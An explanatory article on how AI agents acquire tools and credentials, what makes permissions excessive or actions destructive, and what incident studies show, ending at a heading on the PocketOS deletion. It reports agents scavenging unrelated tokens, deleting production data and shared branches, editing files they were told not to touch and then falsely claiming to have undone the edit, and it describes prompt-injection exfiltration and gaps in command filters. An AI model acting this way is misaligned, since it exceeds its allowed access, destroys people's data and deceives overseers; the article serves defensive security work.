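# Excessive permissions and destructive tool access in AI agent deployments: kinds of harm and how to detect them

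## How AI agents get tools and credentials

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as a shell (which runs typed commands on a computer), a database query or an operation on a cloud provider's servers. Software companies use agents to write code, test it and maintain the machines it runs on. For much of that work, an agent needs the kinds of credentials an employee would need, such as accounts, keys and saved sign-ins. A credential that lets an agent clean up a test database may also let it delete the live one. In that case, the agent has an excessive permission, meaning one that its task does not need.

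The vocabulary has not settled. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, note that the systems people describe as agents differ widely in autonomy and tool access. They adopt a one-line definition from the programmer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (LLM stands for large language model.)

### The agent loop

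A language model by itself only produces text. A program called the harness acts on some of that text by carrying out the model's tool calls, and it also applies approval rules. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a tool call, which is structured text that names one tool and fills in its arguments, or a message to the user, which ends the cycle. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls that the user did not write.

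An agent with a short tool list can still have broad access. Bolin's sample list has four entries: the shell, a planning tool, web search and a weather forecast. The forecast tool can only look up the weather for a given latitude and longitude. The shell accepts any command, so unless it is sandboxed, it can do anything allowed by the account it runs under or by any credential on the machine.

### One request on its way to the cloud

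A developer might type "clean up the staging database" at a company that runs staging and production in the same cloud. Staging is a copy of the company's system for testing, and production is the live system that customers depend on.

The developer's request could mean deleting old rows, unused tables, or the whole database so that someone can rebuild it. Anthropic makes the coding agent Claude Code, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar request from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code base). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a delete command. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

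In the database case, the model chooses one interpretation and issues a tool call, such as a shell command that deletes the database and creates a new one. It could instead decline or ask a question, but nobody can rely on it to do so. Pirch and colleagues point out that instructions in the prompt, including security rules, influence the model's output but don't enforce anything, and that later text can override them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a model's choice to call a tool as only a proposal, which another part of the system must authorise.

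The harness is the first place where a fixed rule can stop the call. It can omit the tool, block the command, run it in a sandbox (which limits the files and networks a command can reach) or show a prompt asking a person to approve it. Blocking works best for tools that the harness itself implements, such as a file editor, because the harness's own code performs the operation and can check the target. Shell commands are harder to block. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares six major harnesses and explains that a filter can match the text of a command but not its effect. For example, a rule against the delete command `rm` does not stop a line of Python that removes the same file. Databases have the same problem, since there are many ways to write a deletion.

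Next, the cloud provider's command-line program attaches a credential and sends the request over the network. The request can succeed only if the credential's permissions cover it. If the only credential the agent can access is limited to staging, a command aimed at production fails, regardless of why the model issued it.

The command reaches the cloud service last. Google Cloud's access system checks for the required permissions before allowing any action. The great strength of this check is that the wording of the prompt can't affect it. But the service receives only an identity, an operation and a target, not what the developer wrote to the agent. If the account has permission to delete both databases, the service will delete whichever one the command specifies.

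### Identities, roles and policies

Identity and access management (IAM) handles that last check. In Google Cloud's version, an identity (or "principal") is the person or program that makes a request. A permission allows an operation on a type of resource, such as listing projects. Administrators grant permissions in bundles called roles, and each grant gives one identity one role on one resource. A policy is the document that records these grants. Google Cloud's *IAM principals* defines a service account as an account for a machine workload rather than a person.

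An agent's access depends on where an administrator grants a role as well as which role it is. Google Cloud organises resources in a hierarchy of organisation, folders, projects and individual resources such as databases and machines. A role granted at one level applies to everything below it. Suppose the staging and production projects share a folder, and an administrator saves a step by granting the agent's service account a database-administrator role on that folder. The agent can now delete the production databases, but the production project's own policy doesn't list the grant. To find it, a reviewer also has to read the policies of every folder above the project and of the organisation.

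Effective permissions are what an identity can do once all policies, roles and limits have had their say. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* sets out the arithmetic for Amazon's cloud. For an identity inside a company's organisation, and a resource with no policy of its own, it comes to

effective permissions = (I ∩ B ∩ O) − D

Here I is what the identity's own policies allow, B is what its permissions boundary allows (a ceiling that administrators can set for one identity), O is what the organisation-wide limits allow, and D is anything that a policy explicitly denies. A policy on the resource complicates this, because within one account it can grant access that the identity's policies do not. If an agent's policies allow reading, writing and deleting but its boundary allows only reading and writing, the agent cannot delete. If an administrator then removes the boundary, the agent can delete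 without any change to its policies.

A token is a credential, often short-lived, that further limits access through scopes, which are labels such as `files:read` that restrict what its holder may do. Scopes are coarse; Surapani and colleagues give the example of `email.send`, which permits sending mail but does not specify the recipient or the task. A scope for deleting databases would likewise cover both production and staging unless the service offers finer controls.

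### The Model Context Protocol

An agent's tools can come with its harness or from outside. A common way to connect outside tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions.

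Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a host, which is the application around the model, and servers, which offer tools and may run on the user's machine or across the internet. The host requests a server's tool list and passes it to the model. When the model picks a tool, the host forwards the call, and the server does the work and returns the result. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of `execute_sql`, which takes a region and a free-text SQL query. SQL can be used to read a database or to delete it, so what the tool can do depends on the credential the server uses, not on the tool's name and arguments alone.

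The Model Context Protocol requires servers to implement access controls but only recommends that a person be able to deny calls. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes the use of tokens and scopes optional. If a remote server uses them, it should answer a call that exceeds the token's scopes with an error naming the missing scope. The client can then request a new token that covers both the old scopes and the missing one, so an agent's permissions can grow during a long job. A local server that communicates with the host through standard input and output uses whatever credentials are already in the machine's environment.

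Mixing tools creates two further gaps. Bolin writes that Codex's sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, and tools from MCP servers have to supply their own protection. Users also routinely combine several servers in one session, and Model Context Protocol (2026) argues in a post on the protocol's blog that this makes risk depend on the whole session, not on any single server. A tool that reads private files and a tool that sends messages can together leak the files, even if each looks reasonable within its own server.

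### Four sources of authority

An agent can come by its authority in four ways, and one agent may use several at once.

Many agents run under their user's account. Zhong and colleagues note that agents on a local machine operate with the user's privileges. Such an agent can open any file the developer can, and the developer's earlier sign-in to a cloud provider's command-line program may still work for it. The agent can therefore have access to production without anyone deciding to grant it, because the developer already had that access.

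An agent that runs in the background without a user present can have its own account, which lets administrators restrict its permissions without changing anyone else's. Microsoft offers a special type of identity for such agents and recommends against using an ordinary user account or a service principal, its traditional equivalent of a service account. Access rules for human sign-ins do not apply correctly to an agent in a user account, and a service principal has no mandatory human sponsor and no log entries that mark it as an agent. Administrators may not have created an agent's account deliberately, since Google Cloud, for example, creates some service accounts automatically when a customer enables certain services and leaves the customer to manage them.

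Someone can also give the agent a token or a key. In Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow, the agent receives a user's delegated token and exchanges it to act with that user's permissions. An API key is cruder. It is a fixed secret that a program sends with its requests. Surapani and colleagues stress that holding the key is enough to use it, so the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from anything else that has the key.

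Finally, an agent can find a credential in files it can read. In one case from Anthropic's log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking, searched environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. In April 2026, an agent used a token from a file unrelated to its task to delete the production database of the software company PocketOS, according to a report in the AI Incident Database (2026). Agents often run where they could find credentials. For example, Microsoft (2026) describes agents with access to secrets, repository data and a shell inside the automated pipelines that build and test software.

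An inventory of deliberate grants does not show which other credentials an agent could find, because it lists identities and what somebody gave to each one. For the agent, it lists the service account, its roles, and the token in its settings. A thorough inventory will also contain the found token, but under its proper owner, perhaps a deployment script. The only link between that token and the agent is a file the agent can read, and no policy records that access to the file also allows the agent to delete a database. The cloud service cannot detect the mismatch because it accepts the token from anyone who presents it, and its audit log (the record of who did what) may well name the script. One token may also open a store that holds others, so tracing what the agent can reach has no natural end. A realistic estimate of an agent's authority therefore has to include everything that the secrets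 within its reach allow.

Surapani and colleagues describe a related problem, the "shadow agent", which nobody has registered and which uses shared keys or credentials on someone's machine. They propose extending the inventory into a map of which tools each agent can call, which data can influence it and who is responsible for it. To cover credentials that an agent finds, the map would also have to list the secrets in every file the agent can read.

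### Tools, credentials and approvals

Three layers of settings determine whether the agent in the example can delete production. They are usually kept in different places, and different people may be responsible for them. The tool layer, set in the harness's configuration and the list of MCP servers, determines which functions the agent can call. The credential layer consists of roles, policies and token scopes, and determines what those calls can do. The approval layer determines which calls run immediately and which wait for a decision.

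A deletion succeeds only if all three layers allow it, but restricting some layers helps more than restricting others. Removing a dedicated delete-database tool changes little if the agent still has a shell. Narrowing a credential's permissions limits every tool that uses it, though the agent can still use any other credentials it can reach.

Approval varies most from product to product. In the comparison by Zhong and colleagues, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot asked before a built-in tool changed a file inside the project, while Codex CLI, OpenCode and Cursor did not. Users don't necessarily scrutinize what they approve, and Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of approval prompts. On several of Anthropic's plans, a classifier (a model that judges proposed actions) now replaces the prompts by default. The harness returns to manual approval after three blocks in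 a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. In the design that Anthropic describes, some calls skip the classifier, including file reads and edits inside the project. An agent can therefore open a configuration file containing a production token without any approval, and the classifier checks the agent's actions only when it tries to use the token.

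## When a permission is excessive and when an action is destructive

People call a permission excessive if an agent never uses it, or if the agent uses it but its task does not need it. Fixing one of these problems can leave the other in place. People also use "destructive" loosely, both for a deletion that a backup reverses in a minute and for the loss of a company's only copy of its customer records.

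### Granted, needed and used permissions

Three sets give "excessive" an exact meaning. For one agent doing one job:

- G (granted) contains the permissions the agent holds.
- N (needed) contains the permissions the job requires.
- U (used) contains the permissions the agent exercises over some period.

A permission here means one operation on one resource, such as deleting rows from the staging database. Let G be the set of permissions an agent effectively has, including anything it could do with credentials it finds, and let N be the set it needs. The excess is G − N, the permissions it has but doesn't need. Most tools for finding excess instead measure G − U, where U is the set of permissions the agent has used, because logs show which permissions were used but there is no record of which were needed.

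Suppose an agent that repairs failed data imports holds 40 permissions but needs only 6 of them for its job. Over three months, it uses 5 of those 6 and 2 that it doesn't need.

| | Used | Unused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Not needed | 2 | 32 | 34 |
| Total | 7 | 33 | 40 |

There are 34 excess permissions and 33 unused ones, but the two sets differ. If an administrator removes all 33 unused permissions, the agent will lose one it needs. This might be the permission to restore a table from a backup, which matters only when an import fails halfway, and no import did so in those three months. The next time one does, the agent will be unable to restore the table. The administrator will also have left two permissions that the agent used but the job does not need. For example, the agent may have read the customer table to check a date format that it could have looked up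 in the documentation. After the clean-up, the agent will hold only permissions it has used, so a tool that measures G − U will find no excess.

Agents often use more privilege than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites tests by Yang and colleagues across 544 scenarios, in which 6 of the 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in more than 30% of cases. Training can reduce this. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to stay within the authority each task required, and its excess-authority errors fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. But this kind of training doesn't remove the unneeded permissions, so a mistake or an attacker's instruction can still lead the agent to use them.

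The set of permissions an agent needs, N, depends on the job, so nobody can tell whether a permission is excessive by looking at it alone. *SkillScope* (2026), a system for checking add-on skills installed in agents, confirms an action as over-privileged only after comparing it with concrete user tasks. More than one set of permissions may be enough for the same job. For example, an agent could correct a record with permission to update it, or with permission to delete it and insert a new one. The sensible choice is the set that would do less harm if misused.

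Published figures on excessive permissions mostly measure how many of the granted permissions are used. Microsoft's *CloudKnox Permissions Management CIEM White Paper* defines a "Permissions Gap" as the difference between permissions granted and permissions used. Microsoft (2023) reported, in a 30 March post about its *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, that cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, a figure that Parkinson and colleagues cite. The figure covers the accounts of people and ordinary programs, so it is weak evidence about today's agents. It also depends on how many permissions exist. Microsoft's report counted over 40,000 that administrators could grant, so an account with a broad administrator role will use a tiny percentage of its permissions however busy its holder is.

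Other figures are similar, though they measure slightly different things. Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) found that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of the permissions they held. The security company Permiso put the share used at 5.3% across users and roles in 2022, according to Dark Reading's *Cloud Apps Still Demand Way More Privileges Than They Use*. Parkinson and colleagues also cite a 2022 paper by Koishybayev and colleagues, *Characterizing the security of GitHub CI workflows*, which found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs that build and test code) were over-privileged. The cloud figures support the conclusion that most cloud permissions go unused, but they don't show how many of those are unneeded.

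### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The principle of least privilege predates AI agents by half a century. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, wrote that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so the principle applies even when there is no attacker. They also pointed out that when fewer programs hold a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to audit if someone misuses it.

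Saltzer and Schroeder also observed that wrongly refused access is noticed quickly, because somebody cannot do their work, while wrongly allowed access may go unnoticed in normal use. This helps explain why excess permissions build up. In the import example, the missing restore permission will cause a failed job and a complaint, but the unneeded access to customer data will cause neither. Saltzer and Schroeder did not treat their principles as absolute rules, however. They saw a violation as a sign of possible trouble, which the designer should either account for or show to be unimportant.

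*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a failure that least privilege only partly prevents. Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, had a compiler that recorded statistics about its own use. To let it write the statistics file, the staff gave it permission to write any file in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing file because the compiler had permission to write to that directory.

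The compiler had permission to write every file in that directory but needed to write only the statistics file. Limiting its permission to that file would have protected the billing records. But a user could still have named the statistics file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler would have overwritten it using a permission it needed. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, with no way to indicate which it was using for a given write. He proposed using capabilities, which are references that identify a file and authorise access to it. The compiler would hold its own capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output.

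An agent with a service account can become a confused deputy in the same way. It may read an email from a stranger and carry out an instruction in it with its own permissions. Comparing G with N will not reveal this risk if the agent needs those permissions for its proper work.

### Excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, uses the broader term "excessive agency" for a weakness that lets a system take damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever caused that output. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* lists excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy as root causes.

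OWASP illustrates excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy with an assistant that summarises a user's email. The developer installs a plugin that can send messages as well as read them. An attacker emails the user a hidden instruction, and the assistant searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it to the attacker. The developer could have prevented this by choosing a plugin that only reads mail (less functionality), by signing in with a read-only scope (fewer permissions), or by making the user review and send each message (less autonomy).

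These remedies correspond to the tool, credential and approval layers. A read-only plugin or a read-only scope prevents the agent from sending mail, so either one shrinks G − N. Requiring the user to press "send" adds a check on how the system uses its ability to send. An agent can therefore have too much autonomy without any excessive permission, for example if its job is to send mail and nobody reviews the messages.

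OWASP has since moved Excessive Agency up its list of the ten greatest risks for applications built on language models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports a rise from sixth place to third in the current edition, which OWASP (2026) dates to 3 August 2026. OWASP's announcement of 2 September also puts it third, but only in a quotation from Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity. The ranking combines practitioners' judgement with incident records. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection, which is first, would not make the top ten on incidents alone. Bargury, whose company backs the project, says that practitioners' judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on Excessive Agency.

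### What makes an action destructive

A destructive action removes or overwrites something that nobody can easily and completely restore. The definition depends on recovery, so a command's name is not enough to classify it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes by what it would take to undo them. The examples below are invented.

| Class | What recovery involves | Example |
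|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to undo | Reading a list of open bugs |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further step gets acceptably close, at a bounded cost | Cancelling a booking for a small fee |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Deleting a database that only the provider's support staff can restore |
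| R4, irreversible | Nothing recalls or makes up for the effect | Deleting the only copy of a research dataset |

Deletions and overwrites in R3 and R4 are destructive. Those in R2 are borderline, because somebody has to decide whether the cost and the remaining difference are acceptable. *Revisable by Design* (2026), which uses its own classes, likewise counts an action as irreversible if compensating for it would be prohibitively expensive. The same command to delete a database is destructive at a company that needs a week to rebuild it from paper records, but not at one that can restore it from a copy in ten minutes.

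Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring something exactly: a complete record of the earlier state must exist, the agent must already have the authority to write it back without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. An audit log may meet the first condition but fail the other two. The Model Context Protocol's label for destructive tools covers none of these conditions, since it includes no information about backups or who may restore them.

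Undoing an agent's action can also destroy later work, and a check can miss the loss. In one set of tests by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's mistake but also erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. Merging the changes line by line kept the colleague's work in all four. In a database test, they undid the creation of a table by deleting it, which also deleted a row that someone had added since. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a check against that state would have passed. These were small tests on files and databases made for the purpose, and they don't show how often such losses happen.

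Blast radius, a separate measure of harm, is the set of systems, data and people that one wrong action can affect. Deleting someone's unsaved draft may be irreversible, but it affects only that person. A bad network setting may cut off every customer and take a minute to fix. Such an outage can do serious harm without being destructive in the strict sense. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving the state of a resource before every destructive action and describes this as reducing the blast radius of failures. By the definition used here, a saved copy makes the action easier to reverse but doesn't reduce its blast radius, because the wrong command still affects just as many systems. Limiting which systems a credential covers does reduce the blast radius.

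### Deletion, overwriting, disclosure and spending

People can take longer to notice overwritten data than deleted data. If a table is deleted, a program that needs it will fail, and somebody will probably look for a backup. But when Hardy's compiler replaced the billing records with debugging text, the file still existed under the same name. Before anyone notices such a loss, a nightly backup may copy the wrong contents and eventually replace the last good version.

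Disclosure is irreversible but not destructive. The owner of a leaked document still has it, but somebody else now has it too. Even excellent backups therefore protect a company only against deletion, not against leaks. Waghmare and Sufi put deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even when the sender can delete the message afterwards. A company can partly remedy some leaks, for example by cancelling a leaked password, but it has no such remedy for a leaked medical history.

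Spending is different again, since it is often partly reversible. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, price an action by its residual loss, which is what remains after every available refund, recovery and cancellation. A cancelled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract can have the same face value and very different residual losses. In their simulation of purchasing agents, a buyer recovers a fraction r of a purchase worth v and loses

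v × (1 − r)

On average r is 0.75, so the expected loss on a $15,000 purchase is $3,750. Their system charges the agent's budget $7,800, or 52% of the price, because it bases the charge on the 95th percentile of losses instead of the average. They note that some harms, such as lost data and legal exposure, may not convert into money, and they allow for separate scales in that case.

### Excessive and destructive are independent

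A permission can be excessive even if it allows nothing destructive, and a job may require permission to do something destructive. For example, an agent that erases former customers' accounts needs permission to delete data permanently if the law requires the company to keep no copy.

| | Allows no destructive action | Allows a destructive action |
|---|---|---|
| **Needed** | List closed accounts | Permanently erase closed accounts |
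| **Excessive** | List the company's office printers | Permanently erase open accounts |

Whether an action is destructive can change independently of whether the permission for it is excessive. If the company starts keeping copies of open accounts that the agent cannot touch, erasing an open account may stop being destructive, but the permission to do it is still excessive. If the company gives the erasing job to another agent, every permission in the "needed" row becomes excessive for the first agent, even if no setting changes. Perfect least privilege would leave the top right cell as it is, so the agent could still erase a closed account whose owner is in a dispute with the company.

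### Hard cases

If an agent can read a file of secrets, G includes whatever a token in that file allows, even though reading the file changes nothing. Any of those permissions that the job does not need are excess, even if the agent needs to read another setting in the same file. The remedy is to move the token somewhere else. Saltzer and Schroeder raised an early version of this problem by asking whether a user called O'Hara could in any way access a certain file. A proper answer has to cover whether O'Hara can change the file's access rules, then whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on.

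A rarely used emergency permission creates the opposite problem, because it appears in G − U but may still belong in N. Whether it belongs there depends on how broadly someone defines the job. Restoring a table is part of repairing imports over a year, but not part of checking tonight's import. Judged task by task, the permission is excessive on most nights and necessary on a few. An administrator could grant it only when an import fails halfway. If that would take too long at three in the morning, the administrator might reasonably leave the permission in place. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designers to examine and justify this kind of exception.

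N may include permissions that are harmless alone but harmful together, such as reading private files and sending messages. An agent that ports private code to a public project has to read the code and publish it, so comparing G with N will not reveal the risk. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that requires approval for outbound calls once an agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to recorded runs, including 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. The rule would have paused all 29, while a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes would have paused 18. Over 1,209 ordinary runs, it needed 1,904 approvals, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule. It would have paused the 11 additional attacks only because it treats web page requests as a possible way to leak data.

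The same thing can happen across several agents. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated fifty purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000, at a company willing to risk $250,000 in a day. A price alert prompted many of them to buy at once. Every purchase was within the agent's limit, but the company exceeded its daily limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. Checking a shared running total before each purchase kept every run within the daily limit. Each agent's permission might pass a review on its own, because the excess appears only when the permissions are added together.

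The last case is deletion of a resource along with its backups. A database can't be restored if the same command deletes its backups, or if the agent's credential covers them and the agent deletes them next. A backup makes the deletion reversible only if it is outside the blast radius and someone still has the authority to use it. An inventory entry of "daily backups: yes" is not enough to judge reversibility, because it omits where the backups are and who can delete them.

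### When nobody can list the needed permissions in advance

All of this assumes someone can work out N. For an ordinary program, a developer can read the code and list the operations it performs. No such list exists for a general-purpose agent, because a language model "represents all possible programs at once", as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) puts it. Some needs also emerge only during the job. *Trident* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must pay someone whose name appears only inside an email. Its solution is a policy, set before the agent reads anything, that allows one payment to a vendor on file, up to a set amount, and leaves the name to be filled in later. This works when people can foresee what kind of need will arise.

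*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured how well a program can predict which permissions a task needs from the text of the request. The dataset had 600 invented office tasks, each labeled with the permissions it needed out of a possible 15. On 100 test tasks, a small model trained for this granted at least one unneeded permission in 23% of cases and withheld at least one needed permission in 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples, granted too much in 42% and too little in 11%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a model should withhold a needed permission in under 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90. Neither model met both requirements at any setting tested.

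In those results, predicting permissions for each task removed 84.4% of the risk-weighted permissions that an agent would otherwise have held, compared with 27.9% for limits based on department alone. But some of the permissions it removed were needed. Surapani and colleagues argue that tests of such systems should count false denials as well as prevented attacks. They also want least privilege to apply below the level of the tool, to the arguments of a call, the data it returns and the authority an agent passes to a sub-agent. Noyan's 15 permissions are broader than that, and finer ones would probably be harder to predict.

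Parkinson and colleagues propose to stop treating N as a fixed list. In their example, a coding assistant has to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository, which requires two read-only tools. A common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. A narrower token would suit this task but not the next one, which might be to fix some code.

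Under their "elastic" least privilege, the agent starts with a small baseline. It can request more within an envelope that its owner has set, and each addition is a lease that expires. A separate program issues the credentials and enforces a ceiling, which rules out certain permissions and combinations altogether. Extra permissions also draw on a budget that refills over time. The agent can see the cost of each option and can return a permission early to save money. The cost per minute is

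s × Σ (h × w)

where the sum runs over the extra permissions the agent holds. The weight w reflects what a permission can change (they suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration), and h rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. It equals 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of the combination already present. One forbidden combination consists of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change things. A session with one of the three has a multiplier of 1.5, and a session with two has a multiplier of 3. The issuer refuses any request that would add the third, whatever the budget.

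In a worked example by Parkinson and colleagues, an agent fixing a failed build first leases read access for the diagnosis, adds write access for six minutes, and gives both back. This costs 93 units, whereas taking both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240. In another run, an attacker's text tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gets access to eight private repositories before it can no longer afford more, and the ceiling stops it from publishing. The researchers chose the numbers and present the simulation only as an illustration of the design. Nobody yet knows whether real agents would respond to the prices.

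The proposal answers part of the objection, because an owner no longer has to predict what each task will need. But the owner still has to decide in advance how far the envelope extends and which combinations to forbid. If the envelope is too wide, agents can again hold excessive permissions, though for shorter periods and at a price. The guarantees also require every route to a resource to pass through the issuer, and an agent that finds a production token in a file can bypass it. Time limits are a weak protection against destructive actions, since a six-minute lease is long enough to delete a database. Parkinson and colleagues accept this, and recommend that the ceiling forbid permissions whose misuse nobody can undo, or that each use of them require approval.

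## Deletion, corruption and outages

An agent with more access than it needs can cause five kinds of harm. It can destroy data or stop a service, disclose private information, make an unauthorised change, or run up costs. It can also remove the means to recover or investigate, for example by deleting a backup or a log. One action may cause several of these harms.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, labelled 547 incidents reported by users of AI coding tools. Their categories don't match these five kinds of harm exactly, but most have a near equivalent.

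| Kind of harm | What it covers | Nearest counts among the 547 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of data or service | Deleted or damaged data, or a system that stops or works badly | System degradation 411, data loss 170 |
| Disclosure | Private data or secrets that reach the wrong people | Security breach 101 |
| Unauthorised change | Changes to code, settings or records outside the task | Broken instruction 221, bypassed access control 100 |
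| Cost | Bills and other spending nobody intended | Financial loss 48 |
| Loss of the means to recover or investigate | Missing backups, missing logs, false records | Forged evidence 53 |

The counts overlap because one incident can have several labels. System degradation is a broad label, so the first figure, 411, is not a count of outages. For unauthorised change and loss of the means to recover, the table counts what the agent did because the study has no category for those consequences. The match is loosest for loss of the means to recover, because forged evidence includes made-up test results, which mislead an investigator but do not affect backups.

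### Selection and severity in the 547 incidents

Al Hasan and Biswas studied harm during ordinary work rather than harm from attacks. They started with 16,586 issues (public reports on the code-hosting site GitHub) from the repositories of 13 models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues described safety failures, which left 789. The first author and two annotators read those and kept 547, discarding setup errors, feature requests and bugs with no operational effect.

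The researchers graded each incident from 1 to 5. Grade 4 means severe damage that people can repair with a lot of manual work, and grade 5 means immediate and irreversible harm. They gave 176 incidents a 4 and 150 a 5, together 60% of the 547 incidents. In one grade 5 incident, an agent spent eight hours deleting 3,421 lines of working code and adding 555 lines that didn't work. The user said this had compromised 23 days of development. Some of the harm graded as irreversible may have turned out to be recoverable, because a user may file an issue before finding out whether the files can be restored.

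Unauthorised deletion was much more common than corruption. The study includes 134 incidents of destructive operations and 10 of data corruption. In one of the corruption incidents, an agent's file-writing tool damaged every character that takes more than one byte to store. The true share of corruption is probably higher, because people are slower to notice it.

An agent can also cause an outage without deleting anything. In one incident, a developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code to a live web service and told it not to modify any existing code. The agent edited a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent reported that it had undone the edit, but it hadn't. It had also added a library without checking that the hosting platform could run it. The live service crashed, and the developer had to roll back to an earlier version. The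 agent could write to files it didn't need to change, and it pushed its code before the developer checked it. Restricting it to new files would have protected the configuration file. A trial run in staging would probably have exposed the incompatible library.

More than 65% of the incidents happened while agents were fixing bugs or setting up and configuring systems. Both tasks require changing things, so a link with severe harm is plausible. But they may also be among the tasks that developers give to agents most often, so Al Hasan and Biswas warn against treating a task's share of incidents as a measure of its risk.

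### Why incident catalogues cannot give failure rates

The number of failures in a catalogue depends on three quantities:

recorded failures = runs × failure rate × share of failures that become public and reach the catalogue

A catalogue gives only the number of records, which doesn't show how often an agent fails per run. Suppose agent A runs ten million times and fails once in every 100,000 runs. If a fifth of its 100 failures reach the catalogue, it will have 20 records. Suppose agent B runs 500,000 times and fails once in every 10,000 runs. If a tenth of its 50 failures reach the catalogue, it will have 5 records. Agent B would have a quarter as many records as agent A, even though it fails ten times as often per run.

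Counts of real incidents are also hard to interpret. Al Hasan and Biswas found that the number of failure labels roughly doubled, from 47 in June 2025 to 100 in July. Agents may have become less reliable, or more people may have used them or reported problems. Most of the study's incidents also come from a few tools, such as Claude Code. The researchers attribute this to those tools' popularity and busy issue pages.

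*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is a broader catalogue of 487 events made public between 2022 and early September 2026. The researchers found 602 candidates in 17 types of source, including news reports, security advisories and companies' own disclosures, then merged 115 duplicates. Each record has a source, a supporting quotation and a label showing whether a real person or organisation suffered harm.

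Real harm occurred in 184 of the 487 records, or 38%. This share mostly reflects the mix of sources rather than the rate of harm in use. Of the 202 records that describe attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker, 179 involved real harm. Of the 285 that came from research demonstrations or from vulnerabilities reported to vendors, only 5 did. If there had been twice as many research and vulnerability records, with the same proportion involving real harm, the overall share would have fallen to 24% without any change in how agents behave in use. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, 24% involved real harm, but removing the records from one prolific research website raises that share to 31%.

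The mix of sources can also make harm appear to rise with autonomy. In those 336 records, the share with real harm was 8% for assistants and 54% for fully autonomous agents. But nearly all the assistant records were vulnerability reports and demonstrations, while more than half of the records on fully autonomous agents came from actual attacks and failures. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the full catalogue so that every level of autonomy had the same mix of sources, the shares ranged only from 34% to 45%, with no steady rise as autonomy increased. Autonomy may still increase the risk, but this catalogue can't show that it does.

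The registry lists an agent's tool access as "unknown" in all 487 records, and for 390 of them the sources contain no information on whether a safeguard worked. Nobody can therefore use the registry to calculate how many of the harms agents caused with permissions they didn't need. The registry does show that agents cause harm without any attacker, since 87 of its 92 records of such failures involved real harm. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could affect what they collected and how they labelled it.

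To find out which permission made a harm possible, one has to look at individual cases that somebody has described in detail.

### The PocketOS deletion

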